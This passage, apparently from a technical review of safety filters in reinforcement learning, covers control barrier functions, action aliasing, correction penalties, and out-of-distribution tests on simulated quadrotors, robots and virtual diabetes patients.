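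Filtering made each training step about five times slower, but the policy passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. This is worthwhile on a physical machine, where each step takes real time. Part of the reduction in steps came from starting every episode in a state where the filter could find a solution.

The team also used policies trained in simulation to fly a small real quadrotor, with the filter on. The policy trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for one trained without it and 312 for one trained with a violation penalty.

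Adding a filter after training reduces performance more when the reward conflicts more strongly with the constraint. In tests by Yun and colleagues, where the path led out of the safe set, adding the filter after training made tracking 41% to 45% worse. Kushwaha and Biron added filters to finished SAC policies and adjusted the margins until unsafe episodes were rare. The quadrotor policies lost almost no return, but on the two locomotion tasks the average return fell from 7,267 to 543 because the policies had learned to run far above the speed limit.

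### What a perfect filter costs

Many researchers have assumed that filtering during training limits what a policy can learn. Oh and colleagues proved that this need not be so. They treat the filter φ as part of the environment, so that proposing action a in state s has the consequences of executing φ(s, a). The learner then faces an ordinary problem with

next state drawn from P(· | s, φ(s, a)) and reward r(s, φ(s, a)).

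If a policy comes within ε of the best return in this filtered environment, then by the theorem the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within ε of the best return any safe policy can earn in the original environment.

The filter executes only safe actions, so no policy in the filtered environment can earn more than the best safe policy. A perfect filter also leaves safe actions unchanged, so the best safe policy earns the same return with the filter as without it. The highest return in the filtered environment therefore equals the highest return of any safe policy in the original one. This holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes for an unsafe one, so replacement and projection have the same optimum and can differ only in how quickly and reliably training approaches it.

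The theorem has four main assumptions:

- Every episode starts inside the largest control-invariant set.
- The filter is perfect, so it lets no unsafe action through and changes no safe one.
- The dynamics, the reward and the filter stay the same over time.
- Rewards are bounded, and the learning algorithm is one that converges on ordinary problems of this kind.

Most barrier filters violate the second assumption, because they brake the cart in some states where it could still safely accelerate. If the best safe policy accelerates there, the filter will change its action, and the second half of the argument fails. Training can then find only the best behaviour that the filter permits. Oh and colleagues conclude that a "sufficiently permissive" filter does not reduce the achievable return, but the theorem does not quantify the loss from a filter that is somewhat too strict.

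A filter that is too permissive loses the safety guarantee instead. A filter whose margin adapts during training, like the one Kushwaha and Biron used on the locomotion tasks, breaks the third assumption. The fourth is also hard to meet, since neural network training often has no proof of convergence.

Oh and colleagues used approximate filters in their experiment with a simulated three-wheeled car from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one task the car drives to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circles as fast as possible inside a square wall. They used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe each state is, then built two filters from them. The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the fallback policy, like the backup-policy filters described earlier, and treats a standstill as the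 known safe state.

Over five seeds, the rollout-based filter had zero violations during training on both tasks. The value-based filter had some violations because of errors in the network, but fewer than plain SAC or CPO. The rollout-based guarantee depends on the simulation matching the car, which is easy to arrange on a simulated benchmark.

Filtering did not reduce the return on either task. On the goal task, both filtered policies matched plain SAC, and CPO caught up only after much longer training. On the circle task, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter learned faster than all the others and ended with a clearly higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by preventing crashes, which are common when circling fast near a wall. The best safe return on these tasks is unknown, so it is unclear whether the policies reached it.

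Suttle and colleagues argue that projection undermines the convergence guarantees of the underlying algorithm. A projected policy can put positive probability on a single boundary action, so it has no ordinary probability density, which the standard gradient formulas require. It follows from the theorem that training can avoid this problem by recording the nominal action, which does have a density, and treating the filter as part of the environment. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) also object in *CBF-RL* that a filter can restrict exploration so heavily that a complex robot never discovers efficient ways of moving. The theorem doesn't cover this problem, which comes from filters that are too strict.

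Both sides can be right, because the theorem is about where training could end up, and a run can stall long before that.

### When many proposals become one action

Many algorithms for continuous actions train two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the return that follows an action. The actor is the policy, and training shifts its actions in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

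Projection can remove that direction. At 4 m and 5 m/s, every proposal from +2.8 to +4 leads to the same executed action, and so to the same reward and next state. An accurate critic therefore gives all these proposals the same value. If the best action is to coast and the actor proposes +4, the critic's output doesn't show that a lower proposal would be better. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

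They compare two places to put the filter. If it belongs to the environment, the critic rates nominal actions and the learning algorithm needs no changes. If it belongs to the policy, the projection becomes the last layer of the actor, as in PS2-RL. The critic then rates executed actions, and training differentiates through the projection:

change in return = (∂Q/∂u_exec) · (∂u_exec/∂u_nom) · (change in u_nom),

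where Q is the critic's estimate. For the cart, u_exec is the smaller of u_nom and 2.8, so the middle factor is 1 below 2.8 and 0 above it. With several action dimensions, only the direction at right angles to the boundary disappears, and the actor can still move along the boundary. Where two constraints meet in a corner, more directions disappear.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. For some algorithms with stochastic policies, such as A2C, whose critic rates states instead of actions, the individual updates are also identical. For algorithms that follow the critic's gradient, aliasing impaired learning more when the filter was part of the policy. The zero in the derivative is then exact, whereas errors in a critic trained on nominal actions often leave a nonzero gradient to follow. With a suitable remedy for aliasing, the policy design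 matched or beat the environment design across a range of tasks. The environment design is the simpler starting point because it works with any filter, including one that can't be differentiated.

A critic's errors are not always enough for the policy to learn, however. Kushwaha and Biron used the environment design on CartPole, and 4 of their 10 training runs never learned the task. The failed runs ended with returns between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one failed run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range. In a successful run, it varied by 1.14.

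The correction penalty fixed this. Their version subtracts

w · ‖(u_nom − u_exec)/Δ‖²

from the reward, where Δ is half the width of the action range. For the cart, Δ is 4. With w = 0.3, proposing +4 when the filter executes +2.8 costs 0.3 × (1.2/4)² = 0.027, while proposing +3 costs less than 0.001. The amounts are tiny, but they give the flat region a slope that leads back to the safe actions. With this weight all four failed runs recovered, with returns of 134 to 137 and no violations, and the healthy runs were unaffected. With w = 1, one run recovered only partially.

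A large penalty weight tends to keep the policy away from the boundary, because policies explore by adding randomness to their actions, and near the boundary the filter has to correct some of them. This probably explains why the quadrotor's return in the table above fell from 214 to 202 as the weight rose from 1 to 100. Without the randomness, the penalty would not lower the best safe policy's return, because that policy could propose its safe actions directly and never need a correction.

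When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward doesn't help, because the zero derivative remains. The usual remedy is to add the size of the correction directly to the actor's training objective. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to estimate future corrections, which is closer to what the reward penalty does when the filter is part of the environment.

Masking avoids aliasing because the actions the policy can choose are all distinct. Replacement maps even more proposals to the same action than projection does. But a fallback such as full braking usually earns less reward than a good safe action, so the critic's estimate drops at the boundary instead of levelling off. This may be one reason for replacement's good results in the 2022 benchmark.

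Some implementations train the critic on executed actions while the actor still proposes nominal ones. The critic must then evaluate actions it has never been trained on. For the cart at 4 m and 5 m/s, the critic's training data contain no actions above +2.8, so its estimate for +4 is an extrapolation. When Kushwaha and Biron tried this design, it also made training about six times slower, because the filter had to solve an extra optimisation problem for every training target.

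The results were the same as with nominal actions on seven of eight tasks. On CartPole tracking, one of five runs stalled even with the correction penalty, and 92% of its episodes contained a violation. The average return of 115 does not show that failure, which is a reason to report the worst seed as well as the mean.

PPO has a related problem, because it usually draws actions from a Gaussian distribution, whose mean can drift outside the range of possible actions. Kushwaha and Biron used a Beta distribution, which stays within that range. When they used a Gaussian instead, the average return on the CartPole holding task fell from 136 to 58, and one run violated a constraint in every episode.

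### Removing the filter after training

A policy that has always had a filter may never have experienced the consequences of an unsafe action, so it may not learn to avoid danger by itself. If it did learn this, its designer could remove the filter at deployment and save computation.

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, trained a small robot to drive to a goal past an obstacle. Policies trained with the filter learned to reach the goal, but drove straight through the obstacle when the filter was turned off. The critic had given high values to positions inside the obstacle. This makes sense, since the filter had kept the robot out of those positions and they were often close to the goal.

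The team also tried fading the filter out by executing a weighted average of the filter's action and the policy's, with the filter's weight falling to zero over training. The policy first learned to reach the goal and later to avoid the obstacle, and by the end it earned nearly the maximum reward without a filter. This method gives up the filter's guarantee during training, so it is suitable only for a simulator.

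*CBF-RL* keeps the filter on throughout training and adds a reward term based on the barrier. Part of this term is

exp(−‖v_nom − v_exec‖²/σ²) − 1,

which is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 for large corrections. Yang and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
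|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When run without the filter, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than one trained with no safety mechanism. Almost all of the improvement in unfiltered performance came from the reward term, since 92.7% and 91.9% are too close to distinguish with 1,000 layouts. The filter still prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. It also seems to have made the policy more robust. When the team added random disturbances to training, the policy trained with both the filter and the reward term succeeded in 91.7% of layouts when run without the filter, compared with 87.6% for the reward term alone.

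This kind of penalty does not always work by itself. Guerrier and colleagues penalised differences from the filter's action but did not execute that action, and their robot learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. One likely reason is that their robot received a reward only on arrival, while the robot in *CBF-RL* also received rewards for progress along the way.

Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and ran it without a filter to avoid solving an optimisation problem on board and relying on noisy state estimates. The barriers used simplified models, such as the robot's horizontal velocity or the position of its swinging foot. The real robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 m high, where a robot trained without the barrier caught its feet and stumbled. These demonstrations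 did not measure failure rates. In the navigation test, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, which gives some idea of how much more often the robot may fail without one.

Kushwaha and Biron also switched off the filter on their SAC policies, which had trained with the correction penalty. The table shows the share of episodes that violated a protected constraint. The last column is for SAC policies that never had a filter.

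| Task | Filter on | Filter off | Never had a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, holding | 0% | 29.5% | 32.4% |
| CartPole, tracking | 0% | 15.3% | 58.0% |
| Quadrotor 2D, tracking | 0.4% | 2.1% | 39.2% |
| Other three quadrotor tasks | 0% | at most 0.1% | at most 2.8% |

The quadrotor policies trained with SAC through the filter were nearly safe without it, but so was plain SAC on three of the four tasks. The clearest sign that a policy learned the constraint is on Quadrotor 2D tracking, where SAC trained through the filter was unsafe in 2.1% of episodes without it, compared with 39.2% for plain SAC. On CartPole holding, the policy learned almost nothing about the constraint. The learning algorithm also matters. PPO policies trained through the filter on Quadrotor 2D tracking were unsafe in 37.0% of episodes without it, close to the 40.0% for plain PPO.

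In the locomotion tasks, switching the filter off raised the share of unsafe episodes from 28.0% to 83.6% on HalfCheetah, so those policies clearly depended on the filter. On Walker, the share barely changed, from 79.7% to 80.0%. The filter failed to keep most Walker episodes free of violations even when it was on, so the small change is little evidence of whether the policy depended on it.

Keeping the filter on at deployment is the sensible default. A correction penalty is still worth using, because a policy that rarely needs correcting is less likely to fail if the filter fails. A good return with the filter off doesn't show that the policy satisfies the constraints, so violations need to be counted as well. In experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the policy with a correction weight of 10 earned a return of 211 with or without the filter, but broke constraints when the filter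 was off.

### Safe but stuck

A filter can also keep a system safe while preventing it from ever finishing its task. For example, suppose a robot on a flat floor can set its velocity directly. Its goal is at the origin, and a round obstacle with a radius of 1 m is centred 2 m to the right of the goal. The robot approaches from further right. Its controller moves it left at a speed equal to its distance x to the right of the goal, and corrects any sideways offset y at a speed of ky.

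If the robot arrives exactly on the centre line, it touches the obstacle at x = 3 m, where the controller outputs a velocity of 3 m/s straight into it. The nearest safe velocity is zero, so the robot stops and stays there. Every step is safe, and the filter makes the smallest possible correction each time. Control theorists call such a resting point an undesired equilibrium.

Whether the robot escapes depends on k. If it touches the obstacle at a small offset y from the centre line, the curved surface turns part of its leftward motion into a sideways slide away from the line at a speed of about 3y, while the controller pulls it back at ky. With k = 1, the robot slides around the obstacle and reaches the goal. With k = 4, it drifts back to the point where it gets stuck, as do robots from a whole region of starting positions. Without the obstacle, the robot would reach the goal with either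 controller.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) address this in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* by training the controller and the filter's settings together. Their method keeps the safe set fixed and adjusts the controller's gains (such as k), the rate α in the barrier condition, and the weights that define which safe action is "nearest". These weights determine whether the filter tends to change the forward or the sideways motion. Training simulates the filtered system from 512 starting points at a time and reduces the distance to the goal, both along the way and at the end. After each update, the controller must still be one that would reach the goal without the filter.

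The experiments covered three planar problems with a robot like the one above. Inside a disc-shaped safe region, the untrained system had two undesired equilibria, one of which attracted nearby trajectories, and training removed both. With a single round obstacle, training left only an unstable equilibrium, which the robot leaves after the slightest push. With five elliptical obstacles and outer walls, the untrained system had three attracting equilibria. After training, all remaining equilibria were unstable, and every trajectory from the sampled starting points reached the goal.

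With this kind of controller, an obstacle in open space always creates at least one such equilibrium point. The robot passes the obstacle on the left or the right depending on where it starts, and between these two sets of starting positions there must be some from which a continuous controller does neither. The best possible outcome is therefore an unstable equilibrium, and in practice a little noise is usually enough to get the robot moving again. The method guarantees that the controller stays stable during training only for linear systems with linear controllers, not for neural network policies.

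The filter's weights can still help a learned policy. Guerrier and colleagues used a filter that penalised changes in speed 500 times as heavily as changes in steering, so their robot tended to turn away from an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it. Training with the filter on also lets a policy learn that driving straight at an obstacle earns no reward, which it cannot learn if the filter is added only at deployment.

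## Testing outside the training conditions

Most of the tests described so far used the same conditions as training, apart from new starting positions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test changes something that stayed fixed in training. The cart shows why the possible changes need separate tests:

- Dynamics: on a wet floor, the same brake command slows the cart less, so the filter underestimates the stopping distance.
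- Layout: moving the wall makes no difference to a filter that measures the distance to it, but it can mislead a policy that has learned where the wall usually is.
- Users: when a person has to carry out the agent's recommendations, the result depends on that person's body and willingness.
- Length: small risks and small errors have more time to accumulate in a longer run.
- Delay: if commands take effect one step late, the cart keeps accelerating for a step after the filter has decided to brake.

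If the filter's margin was fitted to data on one policy's behaviour, it can fail after the policy is retrained, so retraining also counts as a change in conditions.

Four recent studies, all in simulation, together cover most of these changes. Minjae Kwon led three of them, on diabetes, on robots with hidden physical properties, and on rearranged layouts. The fourth is Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotor study.

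### Trained on one patient, tested on nine others

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests whether a policy that is safe for one diabetes patient is also safe for another. The simulator models how food and insulin change a person's blood glucose. Every five minutes, the agent can recommend a dose of insulin, something to eat, or both. Glucose should stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Too much insulin pushes it below that range, which is the more immediate danger, and too little lets it rise above. Because food and insulin act slowly, the effects of a mistake may not appear for some time.

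The virtual patients fell into nine groups, one for each combination of three age bands and three kinds of treatment: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. In each group, the team trained on one patient and tested on nine others. The patients differed in properties that the agent cannot observe, such as insulin sensitivity. The team trained eight algorithms, with three random seeds each. All eight limit the expected total cost of an episode and do not check individual actions. The table shows the share of time that glucose stayed in the healthy range.

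| Algorithm | Training patient | New patients | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

PCPO never learned the task. The other seven algorithms lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in range on new patients, or two to three hours a day. The study's safety targets were more than 80% of time in range and a score below 5 on the Risk Index, a clinical measure that gives extra weight to dangerous lows. On average, all seven algorithms met both targets on the training patients but missed both on the new patients.

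Training episodes lasted one day and test episodes lasted seven, but the longer tests probably don't explain any of the drop. According to an appendix, the tests on the training patients also lasted seven days, so any effect of length would be present in both columns, and the difference between them would come from the change of patient. The study has no one-day test on new patients, so it cannot show whether control gets worse as the week goes on.

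Training on a single patient makes this a severe test. A policy trained on many virtual patients might lose much less, but the study did not include one.

### A shield that only lowers the odds

Kwon and colleagues then added a "predictive shield" to the finished policies. It is a shield only in a loose sense, because it relies on a neural network's forecasts. The network forecasts glucose over the next two hours for each combination of the doses the policy ranks highest and every possible meal size. It adapts to each patient by fitting a few weights to that patient's data. The shield penalises an action if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above a limit somewhat under 180.

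The shield makes a risky action less likely but does not forbid it. It adds a fixed penalty β of −5, −10 or −15 to the action's score before the softmax, which multiplies the action's odds against unpenalised actions by e^β. With β = −5, a risky dose that the policy would choose half the time drops to 0.7%. But if the policy is 99% certain of that dose, the shielded policy still gives it 40% of the time, because the dose's weight only falls to 0.99 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0067, compared with 0.01 for all other actions combined. With β = −10, the shielded policy gives that dose 0.4% of the time.

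The forecast check also pauses when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. In this zone, small errors made the shield overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending emergency carbohydrates. Some protection remains, because a fixed rule discourages large doses above 70 and the simulator blocks insulin below 70. Below 60, another fixed rule encourages carbohydrates and discourages insulin. But the edge of the healthy range lies inside this zone, so the policy is largely in control when patients are close to the danger the shield is designed to keep them away from.

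The paper's safety theorem applies if, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε. Any action that passes a threshold of 70 + ε then keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL over the forecast period with probability at least 1 − α. The theorem doesn't cover actions that fail the threshold, which the shield sometimes executes. It also requires a large enough ε. The team set ε to 10 mg/dL, about twice the forecaster's typical error of 4.4. On a test set of unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump to 30 mg/dL, three times ε, for children with type 1.

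### Forecasts against fixed rules

For comparison, the team built a rule-based shield modelled on the automatic cut-offs in commercial insulin pumps. It blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling. Below 70 it forces the patient to take carbohydrates, and above 250 it forces a correction dose if little insulin from earlier doses is still active. Unlike the predictive shield, it excludes actions outright.

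The table shows the results on new patients for policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian. Variability is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean.

| Treatment | Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Variability | Risk Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 31.8% | 5.5 |
| | Rule-based | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 39.8% | 9.4 |
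| | Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 28.7% | 3.9 |
| Type 2, pump | None | 80.1% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 30.0% | 4.9 |
| | Rule-based | 72.6% | 3.7% | 10.4% | 40.4% | 8.2 |
| | Predictive | 93.6% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 24.1% | 2.5 |
| Type 2, no pump | None | 77.6% | 17.4% | 0.3% | 28.9% | 6.0 |
| | Rule-based | 76.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% | 41.0% | 7.2 |
| | Predictive | 81.8% | 9.4% | 1.8% | 33.7% | 4.9 |

The rule-based shield prevented most of the lows but caused many more highs. Across the eight algorithms and three treatments, it made the Risk Index worse in 23 of 24 cases. The exception was PCPO without a pump, where the policy was so poor that fixed rules improved it. The rules tend to set off a cycle in which a forced correction dose overshoots, glucose drops too low, forced carbohydrates push it up again, and another correction follows. Like the naive filter on the cart, the rules react to the present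 reading although the action's main effect comes later. Blocking actions outright did not help because the rules blocked and forced the wrong ones. The study tested only one set of thresholds, so better rules may exist.

The predictive shield raised time in range by about 6 points on average across the three treatments and the seven algorithms that had learned the task, compared with the roughly 10 points these algorithms had lost on new patients. The largest gain was about 14 points, with PPO-Lagrangian on type 2 patients with a pump. For PCPO, the change was between −0.1 and +2.9 points. The shield reweights the policy's own proposals, so it helps little when those proposals are bad.

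The shield also raised glucose variability in the group without a pump, by 4 to 5 points with PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to emergency carbohydrates, which cause a sudden rise in glucose, and regard it as a tradeoff for avoiding a dangerous low. That tradeoff is reasonable for PPO-Lagrangian, which gained over 4 points of time in range. It is harder to defend for RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which gained less than 1 point, because large swings in glucose can contribute to complications even when time in range is good.

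These tests assumed that patients follow every recommendation that passes the simulator's own checks. In a further test, patients accepted only 75% or 50% of them. With CPO, shielded time in range fell from 83.4% at full compliance to 82.7% at 75% compliance and 80.8% at 50%, and the shield's contribution stayed at around 4 points. With CRPO, the shield's contribution dropped from 9.2 points at full compliance to 2.9 at 50%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that worked best in each case. They are also weak evidence of how real patients behave, since people don't skip recommendations at random.

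### Robots with hidden changes in their physics

Hidden properties, such as a patient's insulin sensitivity or a robot's mass and friction, change what an action does. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) used two simulated robots, each with four tasks such as driving to a goal past obstacles or pushing an object. At the start of every episode, the simulator drew new values for gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction, without revealing them to the agent. In training, the values lay between 0.3 and 1.7. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, they lay between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and there were more obstacles.

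The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a),

where s is the state, a is the action, and each g is a neural network that stays fixed after an initial round of training. The weights b come from a least-squares fit to recent transitions. If the floor is slippery, the robot's first few movements shift the weights, and the predictions change accordingly. The policy also receives the weights as an input, so it can adapt too.

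When the robot is near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each one leads. It subtracts a margin from the predicted distance to the hazard, using a wider margin when recent predictions have been poor. It then picks at random among the best-scoring safe actions. If none is safe, it executes the highest-scoring action.

The accompanying theorem bounds the long-run share of steps with a violation by

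δ + ε̄(1 − δ).

Here δ is the chance that the prediction error exceeds the margin, set to 2% in the experiments, and ε̄ is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for steps on which the shield finds no safe action. If ε̄ is 0.1, the bound is 11.8%. The guarantee therefore weakens when safe actions are often unavailable, and the shield does little to prevent this. It usually looks only one or two steps ahead, so it can approve an action that leads to a state with no safe actions.

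In the out-of-distribution test, Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training objective that steers the policy away from costly actions. They compared this combination with six established methods, using three seeds and 100 episodes per trained policy. The combination had the best overall balance of high return and few violations, even though the established methods had the advantage of receiving the true values of the hidden properties. CPO and the Saute method also kept violations low but gave up much of the reward. The shield and the training objective each helped alone, though less consistently than together.

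The out-of-distribution results are published as points on a graph, so readers can rank the methods but cannot get exact failure rates. The test also changed the physics and the number of obstacles together, so the effect of each is unknown. A method might cope well with unfamiliar friction but badly with crowded spaces, or the reverse.

The shield "triggered" on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the robot and task, meaning that the robot was close enough to a hazard for the full check to run. These figures do not measure how often the shield changed an action. The checks and the extra computation for adapting to the physics made episodes 5% to 45% slower to run.

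### Obstacles moved from the centre to the edge

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that can improve without retraining. The policy's network is frozen, but its input includes a record of earlier episodes in the same environment, which it uses to adapt. In the navigation tasks, the agent cannot see the goal or the obstacles and has to infer where they are from past rewards and costs. Some collisions are therefore unavoidable, and the constraint is a limit on the total cost of each episode.

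The shield enforces this budget softly. Four neural networks estimate the future cost of each candidate action, and the shield takes the highest estimate. If this exceeds the remaining budget by x, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e^(−x). An excess of 1 unit leaves the action with 37% of its weight, and an excess of 3 units leaves it with 5%. The method has "barrier" in its name, but it limits total cost and does not keep the state inside a control-invariant set. A theorem bounds how far the estimated budget margin can shrink in one step, but the paper states that this does not certify the safety of the running system.

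In three of the five tasks, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre of the map during training and mostly near the edge during testing. In the other two, simulated walking robots had to reach new target speeds from the same range as in training, which is a milder test. Each result in the table is an average over 100 test tasks, and the baseline is the same kind of policy without the shield.

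| Task | What changed | Cost per episode, unshielded | Cost per episode, shielded | Effect on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Layout | 1.66 | 0.87 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| Point robot | Layout | 4.00 (from episode 3) | 2.99 (from episode 3) | Higher early on |
| Car robot | Layout | 2.95 (from episode 2) | 2.37 (from episode 2) | Higher early on |
| Ant | Target speed | 1.34 | 0.34 | 248 to 324 |
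| HalfCheetah | Target speed | 1.84 | 0.35 | 253 to 154 |

The shield clearly helped on the grid. The figures for the Point and Car robots are less reassuring because they leave out the first episodes, which matter most for a robot that has just arrived in an unfamiliar building. In those episodes, the shielded policies had higher costs than the unshielded ones. When Kwon and colleagues averaged over all episodes and a range of budgets, the shield reduced costs by only 2% on Point and 1% on Car.

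Of the five tasks, HalfCheetah had the largest error in the learned predictions, and in about a fifth of decisions none of the sampled actions passed the check. The shielded policy became very cautious and lost 39% of its return. A hard version of the shield, which removes failing actions whenever at least one candidate passes, had a higher return on this task but also a higher cost.

The same study tested a much longer deployment. The memory of the Point and Car policies holds 1,500 steps, or about 20 episodes, both in training and in use. The team let the shielded policies run for 100 episodes:

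| Robot | Episode | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 20 | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| Point | 100 | 0.34 | 11.5 |
| Car | 20 | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| Car | 50 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Car | 100 | 0.05 | 2.3 |

Point's cost rose almost sevenfold, and Car nearly stopped reaching its goal. Budgets in the main tests ranged from 10 to 50 on these tasks, so an average cost of 11.5 would exceed only the strictest. Limiting the memory to the length used in training did not prevent the decline in performance. Only shielded policies were tested in this longer run, so the fault may lie in the policy, the shield or both.

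A test that stopped at episode 20 would not have shown any of this. In the grid world, too, a policy trained with about 10 episodes of memory did better at episode 10 than one trained with about 50, but by episode 50 the first policy's cost was 4.7 per episode, compared with 0.6 for the second.

### A quadrotor that is 5% heavier

The three shields above predict the future with neural networks and tolerate some violations. Kushwaha and Biron tested a control barrier function outside the training conditions, using the policies from their earlier comparison with penalties and multipliers. They changed one thing at a time: a delay of one step before each action took effect, a constant error in the actions, a 5% increase or decrease in mass, and a steady downward force equal to 3% of the aircraft's weight. Each result comes from 20 episodes for each of five training seeds.

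The filter had no episodes with a protected violation on any quadrotor task under the delay, the constant error or the downward force, but it did have some under the changes in mass. The table gives the share of episodes with a protected violation.

| Change | Task | Filter | Penalty | Multiplier | Plain SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downward force | Quadrotor 2D, tracking | 0% | 0% | 2% | 41% |
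| | Quadrotor 3D, holding | 0% | 1% | 0% | 18% |
| | Quadrotor 3D, tracking | 0% | 16% | 0% | 69% |
| 5% heavier | Quadrotor 2D, tracking | 11% | 8% | 37% | 63% |
| | Quadrotor 3D, holding | 100% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| | Quadrotor 3D, tracking | 100% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% lighter | Quadrotor 2D, tracking | 0% | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| | Quadrotor 3D, holding | 26% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| | Quadrotor 3D, tracking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

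With 5% more mass, every filtered Quadrotor 3D episode broke the altitude floor. This small change matters because the motors can produce only 10% more or less thrust than the original aircraft needs to hover. At full thrust, the original aircraft accelerates upwards at 10% of gravity, or about 1 m/s². With 5% more mass, it accelerates at only 1.10/1.05 − 1 ≈ 4.8% of gravity, or about 0.47 m/s², so stopping a descent of 0.5 m/s takes 27 cm instead of 13 cm.

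Another possible cause was error in the filter's dynamics model, which was fitted to data. Kushwaha and Biron checked this by replacing it with the benchmark's own physical model of the original aircraft. They kept the policies, barriers and other filter settings the same and repeated the same episodes. The new model's one-step errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller, but the results hardly changed. The heavier aircraft still broke the altitude floor in every Quadrotor 3D episode. The only clear improvement was on the holding task with the lighter aircraft, where the share of unsafe episodes fell from 26% to 4%, so the fitted model had caused most of the unsafe episodes there.

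They conclude that the other failures come from the changes themselves and the limited thrust, not from the learned model. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the learned model was not the cause than that the changes and limited thrust were. The physical model was exact only for the original aircraft, so neither filter accounted for the added mass. A filter with the correct mass would start slowing the descent earlier. The heavier aircraft could still hover, and the penalty-trained policies stayed above the floor in about a third of their episodes, so a violation was not inevitable from every starting point. The thrust limit left very little room for error, so the wrong mass in the filter may have been enough to cause a violation.

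The penalty-trained policies did better than the filter with both the heavier and the lighter aircraft, although the filter had matched or beaten them in the original conditions. One possible reason is that a penalty can teach a policy to stay well clear of a limit, which gives it an unintended safety margin, while a filter allows it to operate close to the limit.

Delay affected some systems much more than others. On CartPole, a one-step delay led to a protected violation in 93% of episodes on one task and 100% on the other, even when the filter used the exact physical model. Policies without a filter had similar rates, from 77% to 100%. The same delay caused no violations on the quadrotors, so a good result on one system doesn't remove the need to test another.

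### Which kinds of generalisation have support

The best-supported finding is that a policy can meet its safety limits in training and break them under new dynamics or with a new user. This happened with all seven algorithms that had learned the diabetes task, and the quadrotor tests are consistent with it.

The evidence that filters solve the problem is narrower. Shields that refit their predictions to recent data improved safety when the dynamics changed, but the diabetes patients still had many low-glucose events. When the layout changed, the two robots benefited only after a few episodes. The barrier filter had no violations of the constraints it protected under several small disturbances, as long as the actuators had enough strength left to compensate. No study has shown that safety lasts in a deployment much longer than training, and the one direct test of this had poor results.

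The main tests set the new conditions at the start of an episode, so they don't cover changes partway through, such as a robot picking up a heavy load. None of the four studies used a physical machine or a real patient. Three of them come from overlapping teams that used similar methods, which makes independent replication more valuable.

Anyone testing their own system can learn more by increasing each change until the filter fails. On Quadrotor 3D, a downward force of 3% of the weight caused no protected violations, while 5% more mass caused one in every filtered episode. An operator needs to know the extra load at which violations begin, which lies somewhere between the two. Changes also need testing together, because a delay and a heavier load both use up the same spare thrust.

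## When the unsafe set is wrong or incomplete

A filter enforces the unsafe set that its designer specified. If the states that are actually unsafe differ from that set, the proof still holds for the specified set, but it doesn't show that the system avoids the real unsafe states. The filter's log looks normal in this case, so finding the error requires evidence from outside the filter.

### A wall in the wrong place

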